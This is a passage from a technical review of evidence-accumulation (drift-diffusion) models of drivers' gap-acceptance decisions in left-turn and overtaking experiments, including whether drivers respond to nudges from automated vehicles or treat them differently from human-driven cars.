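The example values also show why the boundaries have to collapse. For a car 120 metres away, with boundaries fixed at ±0.73, the average decision time falls from 0.53 seconds at a TTA of 4 seconds to 0.33 seconds at a TTA of 6 seconds. With boundaries that depend on TTA, it rises from 0.25 to 0.42 seconds. Both calculations make the simplifying assumption that the drift rate and boundaries stay at their initial values. Drivers facing the longer TTA have clearer evidence but require more of it, because they have more time to decide.

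Distance affects the drift rate but not the boundaries, so a greater distance alone should make "go" decisions slightly faster. The measured effect was in that direction but too small to distinguish from chance.

### How well the model fitted

Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted the model to each driver separately and to group averages. The fitted model reproduced the rise in response time with TTA. It also matched the full spread of "go" response times in eight of the nine conditions, which is a harder test than matching averages. In the ninth condition, with the car 90 metres and 4 seconds away, the 16 drivers made only 11 "go" decisions in total, too few to judge the fit.

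Drivers used the two cues very differently. Two seemed to decide mostly on distance, while distance made relatively little difference to another. The model could represent all three with different parameters. It captured the response times of all sixteen drivers but described the choices of one, participant 16, poorly. One misfit in sixteen is a good result for a psychological model, but an AV could not recognise such a driver at a junction or know the other drivers' parameters in advance.

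The researchers then tried two simpler versions with constant boundaries, one with a constant drift rate and the other with a changing drift rate. Both predicted the choices as accurately as the full model, but neither reproduced the effect of TTA on response time.

They concluded that the changing drift rate and the collapsing boundaries are both essential. The comparison supports this more strongly for the boundaries than for the drift rate, because they did not report a version with a constant drift rate and collapsing boundaries, which might have done just as well. The oncoming cars all held their speed and most decisions were over within a second, so the experiment was a weak test of whether the drift rate needs to change.

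A model with eight parameters can fit accidental patterns in the data, so the researchers used cross-validation to check for this. They fitted the model to eight of the nine conditions, predicted the group's average behaviour in the ninth, and repeated this for every condition. The predictions still matched the observed choices and response times, though less closely than when the model was fitted to all nine conditions.

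The model's error in response time was largest when the car was 150 metres and 4 seconds away, travelling at 135 km/h. The researchers took this as a sign of some overfitting and suggested that such a speed may be near the limit of what the model can handle. This condition is also at a corner of the design, so the model had to extrapolate to it, whereas it could interpolate the middle condition from neighbours on every side.

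All of these tests held out types of gap rather than drivers. They show that the model can predict how a group of people will behave at a new type of gap, given plenty of data on the same people at similar gaps. An AV usually has to predict how an unfamiliar driver will behave at an ordinary gap.

The main weakness that Zgonnikov and colleagues identify is the lack of response times for "stay" decisions. A driver who decides to wait does nothing visible, so the recordings don't show when the decision happened. The timing data therefore cover fewer than half of the turns. The data constrain how often the model reaches its "stay" boundary, but not when. In the worked example, the noise-free driver decides to wait after 1.2 seconds, but real drivers could take half or twice as long and these data would not show it.

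The pedal is an imperfect sign of "go" decisions too. The researchers estimate that up to 15% of "go" trials could involve a change of mind, in which a driver accelerates, stops short and lets the car pass. They could not separate these from cases where a driver had already decided to stay and was inching forward. The model cannot represent a change of mind because it stops at the first boundary it reaches. It also leaves out how hard the driver accelerates after deciding, which an oncoming AV would need to know to predict when its lane will be clear.

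### Timing both decisions, and asking drivers how sure they were

Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024), in *How Sure is the Driver?*, obtained the missing response times by asking drivers to press one of two buttons on the steering wheel as soon as they had decided. They also investigated whether the decision-making process can explain how confident drivers feel about their decisions.

Their 17 drivers had an average age of 31 and made 80 left turns each in a similar virtual town. A truck in front of the driver blocked the view at each intersection, then moved away to reveal an oncoming car. The car was 70 or 90 metres away with a TTA of 5.5 or 6.5 seconds, so its speed was between 39 and 59 km/h, much more normal for a town. After each turn, drivers rated their confidence in their decision from 1 to 5.

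As before, drivers went more often when TTA or distance was greater. Response times again rose with TTA, but this time they also rose with distance, for both decisions. Bontje and Zgonnikov therefore made the model's boundaries collapse with TTA + β × d. They also replaced τ with θcrit, which left seven parameters.

They report no evidence that "go" and "stay" decisions differed in average response time. But their regression also lets the effects of TTA and distance differ between the two decisions, so the coefficient they rely on gives the difference in response time only for a car at zero distance and zero TTA. At the gaps they tested, the same regression estimates that "stay" responses were 0.6 to 0.8 seconds slower than "go" responses. When a waiting driver hasn't moved, an AV should probably allow for the possibility that the driver is still deciding.

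Drivers who went gave higher confidence ratings when the gap was large, and drivers who stayed gave higher ratings when it was small. The regression implies an average rating of about 3.0 for going and 3.8 for staying when the oncoming car is 70 metres and 5.5 seconds away, and about 4.2 and 2.9 when it is 90 metres and 6.5 seconds away. Slower decisions came with lower confidence, whether the driver went or stayed.

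Bontje and Zgonnikov compared four models of these ratings. Two used the single accumulator described above, in which evidence for going counts against staying. The other two used a race between two accumulators, one for each option, in which the first to reach its boundary determines the choice. For each design, one model based confidence on the evidence at the moment of decision, and the other on the evidence after one more second of accumulation. The table gives each model's typical error in rating points.

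| | Confidence based on evidence at the decision | Confidence based on evidence one second later |
|---|---|---|
| One accumulator | 0.403 | 0.107 |
| Two racing accumulators | 0.258 | 0.274 |

The single accumulator with continued accumulation fitted best by a wide margin. Without the extra second of accumulation, the same model does badly because the evidence at the moment of decision is always at a boundary, so confidence can depend only on how far the boundary has collapsed. If accumulation continues, a driver who has accepted a large gap keeps receiving evidence in favour of going and becomes more confident, while a driver who has rejected the same gap becomes less confident because the same evidence counts against that choice.

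The choices and response times alone were not enough to determine how many accumulators there are. The racing version fitted them slightly better, with an error score of 1.45 against 1.53 for the single accumulator, but it has ten parameters rather than seven.

The confidence result rests on rather little data. The errors presumably refer to average ratings, since no model could predict individual whole-number ratings that closely. Two distances, two TTAs and two decisions give only eight averages, and each model had four parameters for converting evidence into ratings. The researchers did not test the confidence models on held-out data.

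Another, simpler explanation for the extra second is that drivers had already seen the outcome when they rated their confidence. They gave their ratings after completing the turn, on average 3 seconds after first seeing the car if they went and 6 seconds if they stayed. Bontje and Zgonnikov accept that this may have influenced the ratings, although they had asked drivers to rate the confidence they felt when they pressed the button.

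In the fitted model, ten metres of distance counted for as much as 1.1 seconds of TTA, and the evidence favoured going when the combined score was above 14.0. The car at 70 metres and 5.5 seconds scored 13.1, which favoured staying, and the car at 90 metres and 6.5 seconds scored 16.3, which favoured going.

Average non-decision time, however, was 1.51 seconds, more than twice the entire average response time in the earlier experiment. It accounts for most of the average "go" response time in this one, for which the regression estimate is between 1.5 and 1.8 seconds. Finding and pressing a button takes longer than pressing the accelerator, and the truck may have revealed the car gradually. Measuring "stay" decisions seems to have changed the timing of the behaviour the researchers wanted to study.

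Drivers also changed their minds in 3.4% of decisions, pressing one button and then doing the opposite. In most of these cases they pressed "go" and then stayed. The researchers excluded these decisions from the analysis, but an oncoming AV would have to handle them.

### Do the boundaries really collapse?

Another left-turn experiment casts doubt on the collapsing boundary. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, tested 19 drivers facing an AV that sometimes changed speed. "Go" response times increased with TTA only when the AV braked for a full two seconds. The version of the model that best balanced fit against complexity had fixed boundaries and a starting point two-thirds of the way from neutral to "go". If the evidence favoured neither choice, a driver with that starting point would go more than 80% of the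 time.

The researchers suggest that people told to turn left at every junction may treat going as the default. Participants in the 2022 experiment had similar instructions, but the model fitted to their data had no shifted starting point. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026), a review of such models in traffic, finds that results on shrinking boundaries differ between studies. It adds that other mechanisms for urgency can have similar effects.

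The three experiments support accumulation as a general account of these decisions better than they support any particular boundary. In all three, the preferred model had a drift rate that depended on TTA and distance. When the car held its speed, the experiments gave different results for "go" response times. These times rose with TTA alone in the 2022 experiment and with both TTA and distance in the confidence study. In the third experiment there was no evidence that they rose with TTA, and the researchers could not test the effect of distance because the car always started 80 metres away. Each study ended up with a different boundary. An engineer putting the model in a planner would have to choose between versions that predict similar choices at different moments.

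### What a fixed-base simulator can and cannot show

All three left-turn experiments took place at Delft University of Technology with the same driving software, so they are not independent. They used fixed-base simulators, in which the seat does not move and the driver feels no acceleration.

The simulator let the researchers isolate causes by showing everybody the same gap, varying distance and TTA separately, and repeating each combination many times. They also knew to within a hundredth of a second when the oncoming car appeared. The drift-diffusion model requires this precise timing because its predictions start from the moment evidence becomes available. No road study could offer that degree of control, and it would be unethical to send participants across the path of a real car 90 metres away at 81 km/h.

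The gap sizes themselves are much less likely to carry over to the road. A mistake in a simulator harms no one, and in the overtaking comparison described earlier, simulator drivers left smaller margins than drivers on Spanish roads. In the confidence study, no other traffic followed the oncoming car, so a driver who waited lost only a few seconds. Someone facing a steady stream of cars has more reason to take a marginal gap. The critical values were fitted to this task, so an AV that used them on a public road could overestimate or underestimate the gap drivers require.

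A simulator may also be a poor guide to how a particular person drives on the road. *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* compared 30 experienced drivers on the road and in two simulators. Results from the two simulators largely agreed, and harder scenarios had the expected effects, but performance in the simulators had little relation to the errors that an expert assessor recorded on the road. The study measured driving errors in general, not gap acceptance, but it is still a reason to trust the average effects of distance and TTA more than any one participant's parameters.

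The 16 participants in the 2022 experiment had a mean age of 27. On average they had held a licence for eight years and driven regularly for five, with a minimum of zero. Younger drivers accepted shorter gaps in the simulator data on overtaking, so this group probably accepts more gaps than the driving population would. The sample can show that drivers differ in how they weigh distance against time, but it is too small and too young to show how common each type of driver is. An AV would need to know that to make a sensible first guess about a driver it has not observed before.

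The model is also harder to apply on real roads because each simulator trial has a clear starting point, when the oncoming car appears out of nowhere or from behind a truck. A driver approaching a real junction can often watch the oncoming traffic for several seconds and may have nearly decided before stopping. An AV cannot detect when the driver first looked at it, so the start time of the accumulation and how far it has already gone are both unknown.

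## Overtaking experiments and the models fitted to them

In the left-turn experiments, the driver's car was stationary and the oncoming car appeared at a known moment. A driver who wants to overtake is already moving, chooses when to look for a gap, and takes no obvious action after deciding to stay behind. Two simulator experiments at Delft University of Technology dealt with these difficulties, and the same research group fitted drift-diffusion models to the results.

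### Timing a decision not to overtake

Sevenster, Farah and colleagues (2023), in *Response times in drivers' gap acceptance decisions during overtaking*, devised a way to measure response times for rejected gaps as well as accepted ones. A driver close behind another car has to edge towards the opposite lane to see past it. The response time starts when the car in front stops blocking the driver's view of the oncoming vehicle, which the researchers calculate from the vehicles' positions. If the driver accepts the gap, the response time ends when the centre of the car crosses the line between the lanes. If the driver rejects the gap, the car swerves back, and the response time ends at the peak of the swerve.

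The 25 drivers, whose average age was 26, each faced 84 overtaking situations in a fixed-base simulator. The car in front travelled at 30 km/h, slightly left of the lane's centre so that it blocked the view. A line of six oncoming cars prevented early overtaking. Behind these six cars, 160 or 220 metres from the driver, another car stood still for 1.2 seconds and then accelerated at about 4 m/s².

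Extending the gap from 160 to 220 metres multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 17. Each extra metre per second of the driver's own speed multiplied them by 2.3. Response times rose by 42 milliseconds for every extra 10 metres of gap and fell by 92 milliseconds for every extra metre per second of the driver's speed.

Rejections took about 0.7 seconds longer than acceptances. Sevenster and colleagues suggest this is because drivers who had waited behind a slow car for six others to pass were already inclined to overtake. They also accept that the difference may come from how decision times were measured, because a driver may cross the line before finally deciding to overtake, and may decide to stay before the car reaches the peak of its swerve.

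Faster drivers have a good physical reason to accept more gaps. In the earlier example, a driver who started at the same speed as the car in front and accelerated at 2 m/s² needed 6.7 seconds to gain 45 metres on it. Starting 3 m/s faster than that car, the same driver needs only 5.4 seconds at the same acceleration.

But a driver's speed may also reveal a decision already under way. Between the start and end of the measured response time, drivers who accepted the gap gained about 4 m/s more than those who rejected it. For one driver whose recordings the researchers show in detail, speeds before acceptances and rejections already differed somewhat at the start of this period. The researchers suggest that a tentative preference "leaks" into the driver's use of the pedals. An oncoming AV could use this as an early warning, but it also makes the effect of speed harder to interpret, since some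 drivers may have been going faster because they already meant to overtake.

### Where the driver's speed belongs in the model

The left-turn models have no term for the driver's own speed, which is zero at a stop line. Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2023), in *A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking*, tried adding it in different places and fitted the resulting models to 1,758 decisions from Sevenster's experiment. They made three choices with two options each, giving eight models:

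- The drift rate either included the driver's initial speed or did not.
- The boundaries collapsed either with TTA alone or with everything that affected the drift rate.
- The starting point was either the same on every trial or depended on the driver's initial speed.

They then checked each model against six patterns in the data. Three of the four models with a speed-dependent starting point reproduced all six, and the fourth reproduced five. Models with a fixed starting point reproduced response times poorly, and several reproduced only three of the patterns.

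The response times explain why. Faster drivers accepted gaps more often and more quickly, but took about as long as other drivers to reject them. Making the drift rate depend on speed can produce the extra acceptances but does not easily produce this difference in timing, because in the basic model with a neutral starting point, accepting and rejecting take equally long on average and stronger evidence speeds up both.

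Moving the starting point towards one boundary makes that decision faster and the other slower. Suppose the boundaries are at ±1.4 and the evidence is neutral. From a starting point of 0, both decisions take 1.96 seconds on average. From 0.4, "overtake" decisions take an average of 1.53 seconds and "stay" decisions 2.28. Faster drivers should therefore take longer to reject a gap, but they also close the gap sooner, which strengthens the evidence for staying, so the two effects may roughly cancel out.

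The speed-dependent starting point has this formula:

starting point = 2B / (1 + exp(−b_z × (v₀ − θ_z))) − B

Here v₀ is the driver's initial speed in metres per second and B is the initial height of the boundary. A driver with an initial speed of θ_z has no bias. Faster drivers start closer to "overtake" and slower ones closer to "stay", and b_z sets how strongly speed affects the starting point.

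Mohammad and colleagues preferred the simplest of the three successful models, which has nine parameters. Its drift rate and boundaries both depend on the same combination of TTA and distance. The fitted boundaries hardly collapsed, however, falling by only about a tenth when TTA and distance drop 5 seconds and 45 metres below the critical gap. None of the eight models had constant boundaries, so the comparison could not show whether the collapse was necessary.

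### Thirty drivers and two kinds of nudge

The second experiment, from 2024, added an oncoming car that sometimes changed speed. Mohammad and colleagues recruited 30 drivers aged 18 to 35, half of them women. In each trial, the driver started about 1.5 seconds behind another car on a straight rural road, with three oncoming cars blocking the other lane. Once the oncoming cars had passed, the car in front slowed from 60 to 45 km/h. As the driver edged out to look, a new oncoming car appeared 240 or 280 metres away, with a TTA of 6 or 10 seconds.

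This car either held its speed or made a nudge, a brief change of speed meant to influence the driver's decision. In the weak nudge, it braked at 2.5 m/s² for two seconds, then returned to its original speed over the next two. The strong nudge was the same except that the car braked at 5 m/s².

The researchers also varied what the drivers believed about the oncoming car. In one session they told drivers that the car was an AV and showed it with a roof-mounted laser sensor and nobody inside. In the other session it had an animated driver, and an experimenter at a second steering wheel pretended to control it. Software moved the car the same way in both sessions, so any difference in the drivers' behaviour would have come from what they believed or saw.

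The two distances, two TTAs, three speed profiles and two vehicle types made 24 combinations, and each driver faced each combination five times. Additional gaps with a TTA of 2 seconds discouraged drivers from overtaking without considering the gap. The researchers analysed 3,438 choices and 3,109 response times. They excluded 19 trials with collisions because they could not determine the driver's decision, although an oncoming AV would need to predict such encounters.

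The table gives the main coefficients from their logistic regression. Distance, TTA, own speed and trial number are in standard deviations. Distance and TTA each took two values about equally often, so going from the lower to the higher value is a change of about two standard deviations.

| Variable | Coefficient | p | Effect on the odds of overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial distance | 0.96 | < 0.001 | 280 m instead of 240 m: × 6.8 |
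| Initial TTA | 0.58 | < 0.001 | 10 s instead of 6 s: × 3.2 |
| Driver's initial speed | 0.52 | < 0.001 | One standard deviation faster: × 1.7 |
| Weak nudge | 0.06 | 0.56 | Compared with constant speed: × 1.06 |
| Strong nudge | 0.07 | 0.51 | Compared with constant speed: × 1.07 |
| HDV instead of AV | 0.009 | 0.96 | × 1.01 |
| Trial number | −0.13 | 0.003 | One standard deviation later: × 0.88 |

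There was no evidence that drivers treated AVs and HDVs differently, but the standard error of 0.16 is large enough to allow a modest effect. For a driver who would overtake half the time when facing an oncoming AV, the 95% confidence interval for overtaking when facing an HDV is about 42% to 58%. Some individuals overtook more often when facing an AV and others when facing an HDV, so the average may also hide real differences in how individuals respond.

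The nudges also had no detectable effect, which the researchers had not expected. This estimate is more precise. For the same driver, the interval for the strong nudge is about 47% to 57%, so a large effect on the average driver is unlikely under these conditions.

Neither vehicle type nor nudges had a clear effect on response times. "Overtake" decisions were 1.15 seconds faster than "stay" decisions. Both took slightly longer when TTA was longer. Increasing the distance from 240 to 280 metres slowed only the "stay" decisions, by about a quarter of a second.

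The 1.15-second difference depends partly on how the researchers measured it. They again timed "stay" decisions to the peak of the swerve, but this time they timed "overtake" decisions to the moment acceleration passed 3 m/s². Drivers probably need different amounts of time to press a pedal and to reverse a swerve. The models use the same non-decision time for both, so any such difference has to show up elsewhere in the fit, perhaps as a bias towards overtaking.

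### Four models, and a winner with constant boundaries

In a preprint of the 2024 paper, Mohammad and colleagues compared four models, including the one they had preferred in 2023. All four had the same form of drift rate and non-decision time. They scored the models on ten patterns in the new data.

| Boundaries | Starting point | Parameters | Patterns reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsing | Fixed | 8 | 4 of 10 |
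| Constant | Fixed | 7 | 9 of 10 |
| Collapsing (2023 favourite) | Depends on speed | 9 | 7 of 10 |
| Constant | Depends on speed | 8 | 10 of 10 |

The model favoured in 2023 reproduced drivers' choices but missed three patterns in their response times: rejections took longer than acceptances, rejections took longer at greater distances, and responses took longer at longer TTAs. The model with constant boundaries and a fixed starting point missed only one pattern, that faster drivers were more willing to overtake. A model with constant boundaries and a speed-dependent starting point reproduced all the patterns in choices and response times.

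The low score of the model favoured in 2023 is weaker evidence against collapsing boundaries than it appears. The model's boundaries are b₀ / (1 + exp(−k × (TTA + β × d − θ))), which are constant at half of b₀ when k is 0. The model therefore includes the winning model as a special case and should be able to fit the data at least as well. It probably scored lower because the fitting procedure did not find its best parameters or did not allow k to reach 0.

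The published paper compares only the two models with constant boundaries. Mohammad and colleagues report in a footnote that the versions with collapsing boundaries either turned into constant-boundary models or fitted worse. This supports the narrower conclusion that collapsing boundaries make the models more complex without improving their fit to these data.

The ten-pattern score is also a lenient test. It checks only the direction or absence of each effect, so a model can pass even if it predicts overtaking rates far from those observed. Six of the ten patterns are either the absence of a substantial effect or the basic effects of distance and TTA on acceptance, and three of the four candidate models reproduced all six.

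### Working through the winning model

With its published values, the winning model has boundaries at ±1.4 and this drift rate:

drift rate = 0.05 × (TTA + 0.52 × d − 148)

When d is 240 metres and TTA is 6 seconds, TTA + 0.52 × d is 6 + 124.8 = 130.8. This is 17.2 below the critical value of 148, so the drift rate is −0.86 and evidence accumulates towards staying. At 280 metres and 10 seconds, the sum is 155.6 and the drift rate is +0.38.

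In the second case, the drift rate starts positive but turns negative after 0.49 seconds. The vehicles approach each other at 28 metres per second, so each second the TTA term falls by 1 and the distance term by 0.52 × 28, or 14.6. The sum starts 7.6 above the critical value and falls by 15.6 per second.

The table shows the same calculation for all four gaps when the oncoming car holds its speed. The table's last column comes from the regression and applies to a typical driver in the AV session who met the AVs first.

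| Initial gap | Initial drift rate | Turns negative after | Drift rate after 1 s | Chance of overtaking in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 m, 6 s | −0.86 | Negative from the start | −1.95 | 16% |
| 240 m, 10 s | −0.66 | Negative from the start | −1.33 | 38% |
| 280 m, 6 s | +0.18 | 0.14 s | −1.08 | 57% |
| 280 m, 10 s | +0.38 | 0.49 s | −0.40 | 81% |

A longer TTA raises the initial drift rate by only 0.2. Its larger effect is to make the drift rate fall more slowly, because the approach is slower.

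Even at the largest gap, the positive drift adds at most 0.09 to the evidence, but the driver needs 1.4 to decide to overtake. Most of the tendency to overtake must therefore come from the starting point. The fitted values are b_z = 0.11 and θ_z = 8.48, so any driver travelling faster than 8.48 m/s (about 31 km/h) starts with a bias towards overtaking. The starting point is 0.40 at 13.8 m/s, the median speed across trials, and 0.55 at 16 m/s.

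For a driver at 13.8 m/s who meets the largest gap, the evidence without noise starts at 0.40, peaks at 0.49 after half a second, then falls to the "stay" boundary after 2.7 seconds. The driver overtakes only if noise raises the evidence to 1.4 before it reaches the "stay" boundary. With a noise strength of 1, a rough numerical calculation gives a 44% chance of this, compared with 27% from a neutral starting point.

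This is far below the 81% in the regression, and changing the noise strength cannot raise it that far. Noise averages out, so the mean evidence at the moment of decision can be at most 0.40 + 0.09 = 0.49. If a share p of decisions end at +1.4 and the rest at −1.4, the mean is 1.4 × (2p − 1), so p can be at most 68%. Rounding in the published parameters is too small to explain the difference. The published equations or values may therefore differ from those used for the paper's fitted curves. Anyone using the model in a planner should first refit it to the researchers' public data.

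### Why the nudges may have failed

The nudges changed the gap very little while drivers were deciding. A car that brakes at 2.5 m/s² for two seconds slows by 5 m/s, then regains that speed over the next two seconds. Over the four seconds it travels ½ × 4 × 5 = 10 metres less than a car that holds its speed. The strong nudge doubles this to 20 metres, but after one second it has added only 2.5 metres to a gap of more than 200 metres.

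Many drivers may have decided by then. In the fitted model, at the largest gap, a strong nudge that begins as soon as the car appears adds about 0.07 to the evidence in the first second, which is a twentieth of the distance from neutral to a boundary.

The nudge should have been more noticeable to drivers who took longer to decide, at least if they could judge speed. When the oncoming car started 240 metres away with a TTA of 10 seconds, its initial speed was about 40 km/h, and the strong nudge brought it almost to a standstill. After two seconds of braking, the TTA calculated from the vehicles' current speeds was about 14 seconds, compared with 8 seconds if the car had held its speed.

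Mohammad and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of response. One is that people cannot see such changes from so far away. Nudges affected decisions in the left-turn experiment described earlier, where the car was only 80 metres away. Drivers in the overtaking experiment responded to the initial TTA, so they could apparently distinguish a fast car from a slow one, but it is harder to notice that a distant car has changed speed within the last second or two.

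The other explanation is that the simulator did not show the change clearly enough. If the screen were 1,920 pixels wide and displayed a 90-degree view, a car 1.8 metres wide would, after two seconds, be 9.0 pixels across without a nudge (at 192 metres) and 8.6 pixels across with the strong nudge (at 202 metres). Even a driver with perfect eyesight would struggle to see a difference of less than half a pixel.

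The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but the pixel calculation makes it risky to conclude that nudging would fail on a real road. A test with a real oncoming car on a track would largely settle the question. Sensor range is also a practical obstacle. The sensors described in the section on road observations reach about 250 metres, so an AV might not have detected the overtaking car in time to nudge its driver.

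### From the average driver to a particular one

In both modelling studies, the researchers pooled all drivers' decisions and fitted one set of parameters. This is reasonable for their aim of describing general trends, but it can misrepresent individuals. If half the drivers always accept a certain gap and the other half always reject it, the pooled data would look like the choices of one driver who accepts it 50% of the time. Bontje and colleagues found that 14 of the 28 traffic studies in their review pooled participants this way, and they point out that the resulting parameters may not describe any single person.

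The fitted values also differed greatly between the two experiments. Ten metres of distance had the same weight as 1.1 seconds of TTA in the 2023 model and 5.2 seconds in the 2024 model. If an AV had applied the 2023 values to the largest gap in the 2024 experiment, the initial drift rate would have been −0.43 and the evidence would have favoured staying from the start, although most drivers overtook.

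Some of this instability was probably unavoidable. Sevenster's experiment varied distance but did not control TTA separately, so it is hard to tell from the data how drivers weigh the two. The later experiment varied both, but used only two values of each. The two experiments also defined the end of an "overtake" decision differently.

The best model also changed, from one with collapsing boundaries to one with constant boundaries. Mohammad and colleagues then fitted the constant-boundary model to Sevenster's data. In the preprint they reported that it did better than the model favoured in 2023, but in the published paper they call the two fits qualitatively comparable. They refitted the parameters, so this was not a test on held-out data. Fitting the data from both experiments required a drift rate that varies with distance and TTA and a starting point that depends on speed.

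Later researchers have used the speed-dependent starting point to model whether drivers brake or steer in an emergency. Bontje and colleagues describe two studies of this decision, by Li and colleagues in 2024 and Huang and colleagues in 2025. In Li and colleagues' study, only models with such a starting point and evidence from both surrounding vehicles reproduced faster braking at higher speeds. Both studies use the same simulator experiment, so they provide at most one independent confirmation. The review's last literature search was in October 2026, and it lists no accumulation model of overtaking after the 2024 paper.

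### Overtaking a cyclist with a car coming the other way

Drivers in both Delft experiments overtook from close behind a slow car. A driver who comes up behind a cyclist, however, often decides while still approaching, and can either pass at speed before the oncoming car arrives (a flying manoeuvre) or brake, then speed up again and pass after it (an accelerative manoeuvre). Sevenster and colleagues note that the method for timing rejected gaps probably does not work for flying manoeuvres, because it relies on the driver peering out from behind another vehicle.

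In *Modeling Drivers' Strategy When Overtaking Cyclists in the Presence of Oncoming Traffic*, Rasch and Dozza (2022) used real vehicles on a Swedish airfield. Eighteen drivers, all employees of two automotive safety companies, approached a robot cyclist at about 70 km/h while a robot car came towards them at up to 40 km/h. When the driver was 2 seconds from the cyclist, the oncoming car was either 7 or 10 seconds away. At those speeds the gaps are roughly 210 and 310 metres, similar to those in the second Delft experiment.

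Their model consists of two logistic regressions, one for braking and one for steering. Each uses the distance to the cyclist, the distance to the oncoming car and the sideways distance between the two. It gives the probability that the driver has reacted by a given moment. A planner can update this estimate continuously without treating each update as a new decision, which avoids the inflated predictions described earlier for logit models. But the model does not describe how the driver reaches the decision.

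The model identified the driver's strategy with 99% accuracy on the data used to fit it and 90% on held-out data. The held-out result is impressive, but the test was easier than real prediction because Rasch and Dozza compared the two probabilities at the end of the approach, when the driver steers out to pass. By then, a driver who braked will usually have let the oncoming car go by, so the strategy is largely clear from the vehicles' positions. An oncoming AV would need the prediction several seconds sooner.

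An earlier simulator study, *Modelling overtaking strategy and lateral distance in car-to-cyclist overtaking on rural roads*, also modelled the choice between flying and accelerative manoeuvres. Rasch and Dozza object to its use of the driver's current speed as a predictor. Drivers who intend to wait slow down, so their speed may reflect a decision they have already begun to act on. The same doubt applies to the speed-dependent starting point in the Delft models. A planner can still use speed to predict what a driver is about to do, but a simulation that raises a virtual driver's speed to make it bolder may treat an effect of the decision as its cause.

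Drivers also have to decide when to return to their lane. Rasch, Flannagan and Dozza (2024), in *When Is It Safe to Complete an Overtaking Maneuver?*, modelled this decision for drivers who had just passed a cyclist, using data from a test track and everyday driving. Returning late increases the risk of a head-on collision, while returning early can mean cutting in on the cyclist or hitting them from the side. Drivers returned sooner when an oncoming vehicle was close. An oncoming AV that predicts only whether the driver will pull out would miss this decision, and the possibility that its own braking could give the driver time to leave the cyclist more room.

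## Whether drivers behave differently towards automated vehicles

A planner that uses a driver model built from ordinary traffic will mispredict drivers if they treat an AV differently from an HDV. The overtaking experiment in the previous section found no evidence that they do. However, *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) found that drivers on public roads cut in about 2 metres closer in front of Waymo's cars than in front of other vehicles. Some experiments at junctions have found a difference in behaviour, while others have not.

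### Experiments at junctions

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports a field test on a quiet Dutch road. Eighteen men sat in their own parked cars while a Toyota Prius approached at 40 km/h. Each held up a hand and lowered it at the last moment when he would still have pulled out. The same professional drove the Prius every time, but in some runs it carried a fake laser sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel.

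After a practice run, each participant met the Prius three times as an HDV and six times as an AV. Critical gaps were smaller for the AV (p = 0.001). Before the last three AV runs, half the participants read a note describing the AV as very safe and good at predicting other road users, and the rest read a note warning that it could not always detect its surroundings. The average critical gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds after the positive note, which would bring the AV about 14 metres closer. After the negative note, it fell only from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds.

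When participants later overtook the Prius, they returned to the lane 1.3 seconds ahead of the AV on average if they had read the positive note, and 1.7 seconds if they had read nothing. The distance they kept when following the Prius did not depend on its label. Soni and colleagues point out that drivers in front of an AV leave the AV to keep a safe distance, whereas drivers behind it have to keep that distance themselves.

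A hand gesture is a weak measure of gap acceptance, because participants face no danger when they signal that they would accept a risky gap. The Prius also had a person at the wheel, and participants said they relied on him to take over if something went wrong.

Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, observed how 17 people drove in a simulator. The drivers waited at stop signs while a stream of traffic passed with one usable gap, so short that the car behind the gap would have to brake if they took it. At half of the junctions, that car was an AV. The researchers had told drivers that AVs drove defensively to avoid collisions, but all the cars behaved identically.

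When drivers could earn a bonus by finishing within a time limit, they took 89.0% of the gaps in front of automated vehicles and 69.4% of those in front of human-driven vehicles (p = 0.002). Without the time limit, they took 27.1% and 34.1%, a difference in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance.

Several of the same researchers did not find the effect again in a similar experiment, reported in *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (Unni, Trende and colleagues, 2022). They told drivers that AVs were defensive and also braked faster than people. Twelve drivers made 100 left turns each, with a €1 bonus for every block of ten they finished on time. The critical gap was 3.09 seconds in front of AVs and 3.08 seconds in front of HDVs.

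Gap acceptance rose much more steeply with gap length for AVs than for HDVs. According to the fitted curves, drivers accepted 18% of 2-second gaps in front of HDVs and almost none in front of AVs. For 4-second gaps, they accepted 79% in front of HDVs and nearly 100% in front of AVs. Unni and colleagues interpret this as drivers being more certain about AVs. But the AV curve is based on limited data, because only 15% of the cars were AVs and few gaps were between 3 and 6 seconds long.

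| Study | Setting | Did researchers describe how the AV would behave? | Gaps in front of AVs, compared with HDVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soni and colleagues, early runs | Field test | No | Smaller |
| Soni and colleagues, late runs | Field test | Yes | Smaller still after the positive note |
| Trende and colleagues, no time limit | Simulator | Yes | No clear difference |
| Trende and colleagues, time limit | Simulator | Yes | Drivers accepted the gap more often |
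| Unni and colleagues | Simulator, with time pressure | Yes | Same critical gap |
| Mohammad and colleagues | Simulator, overtaking | No | No clear difference |
| Alhuraish and colleagues | Public roads | Not an experiment | Smaller |

### Does it matter what drivers are told?

Mohammad and colleagues suggest that people behave differently towards AVs only if researchers have influenced their view of AVs beforehand. This would explain why Trende and colleagues found a difference but the overtaking experiment did not.

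The field test is evidence against this explanation, because participants indicated smaller gaps for the AV even before they read anything about its behaviour. Soni and colleagues reported Z = −5.2 (p = 0.001) for those early runs, but with 18 drivers, the statistical test they used cannot produce a Z score beyond about ±3.7. They must have counted repeated runs by the same driver as separate observations, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence.

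The note's effect is also uncertain. Participants always read it before their last AV runs, so practice may explain some of the change. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since those who read the negative note had just as much practice.

Telling drivers that AVs are defensive does not reliably change their decisions. Trende and colleagues found that this description made a clear difference only when drivers were short of time. Unni and colleagues also combined the description with time pressure, but found no difference in the critical gap.

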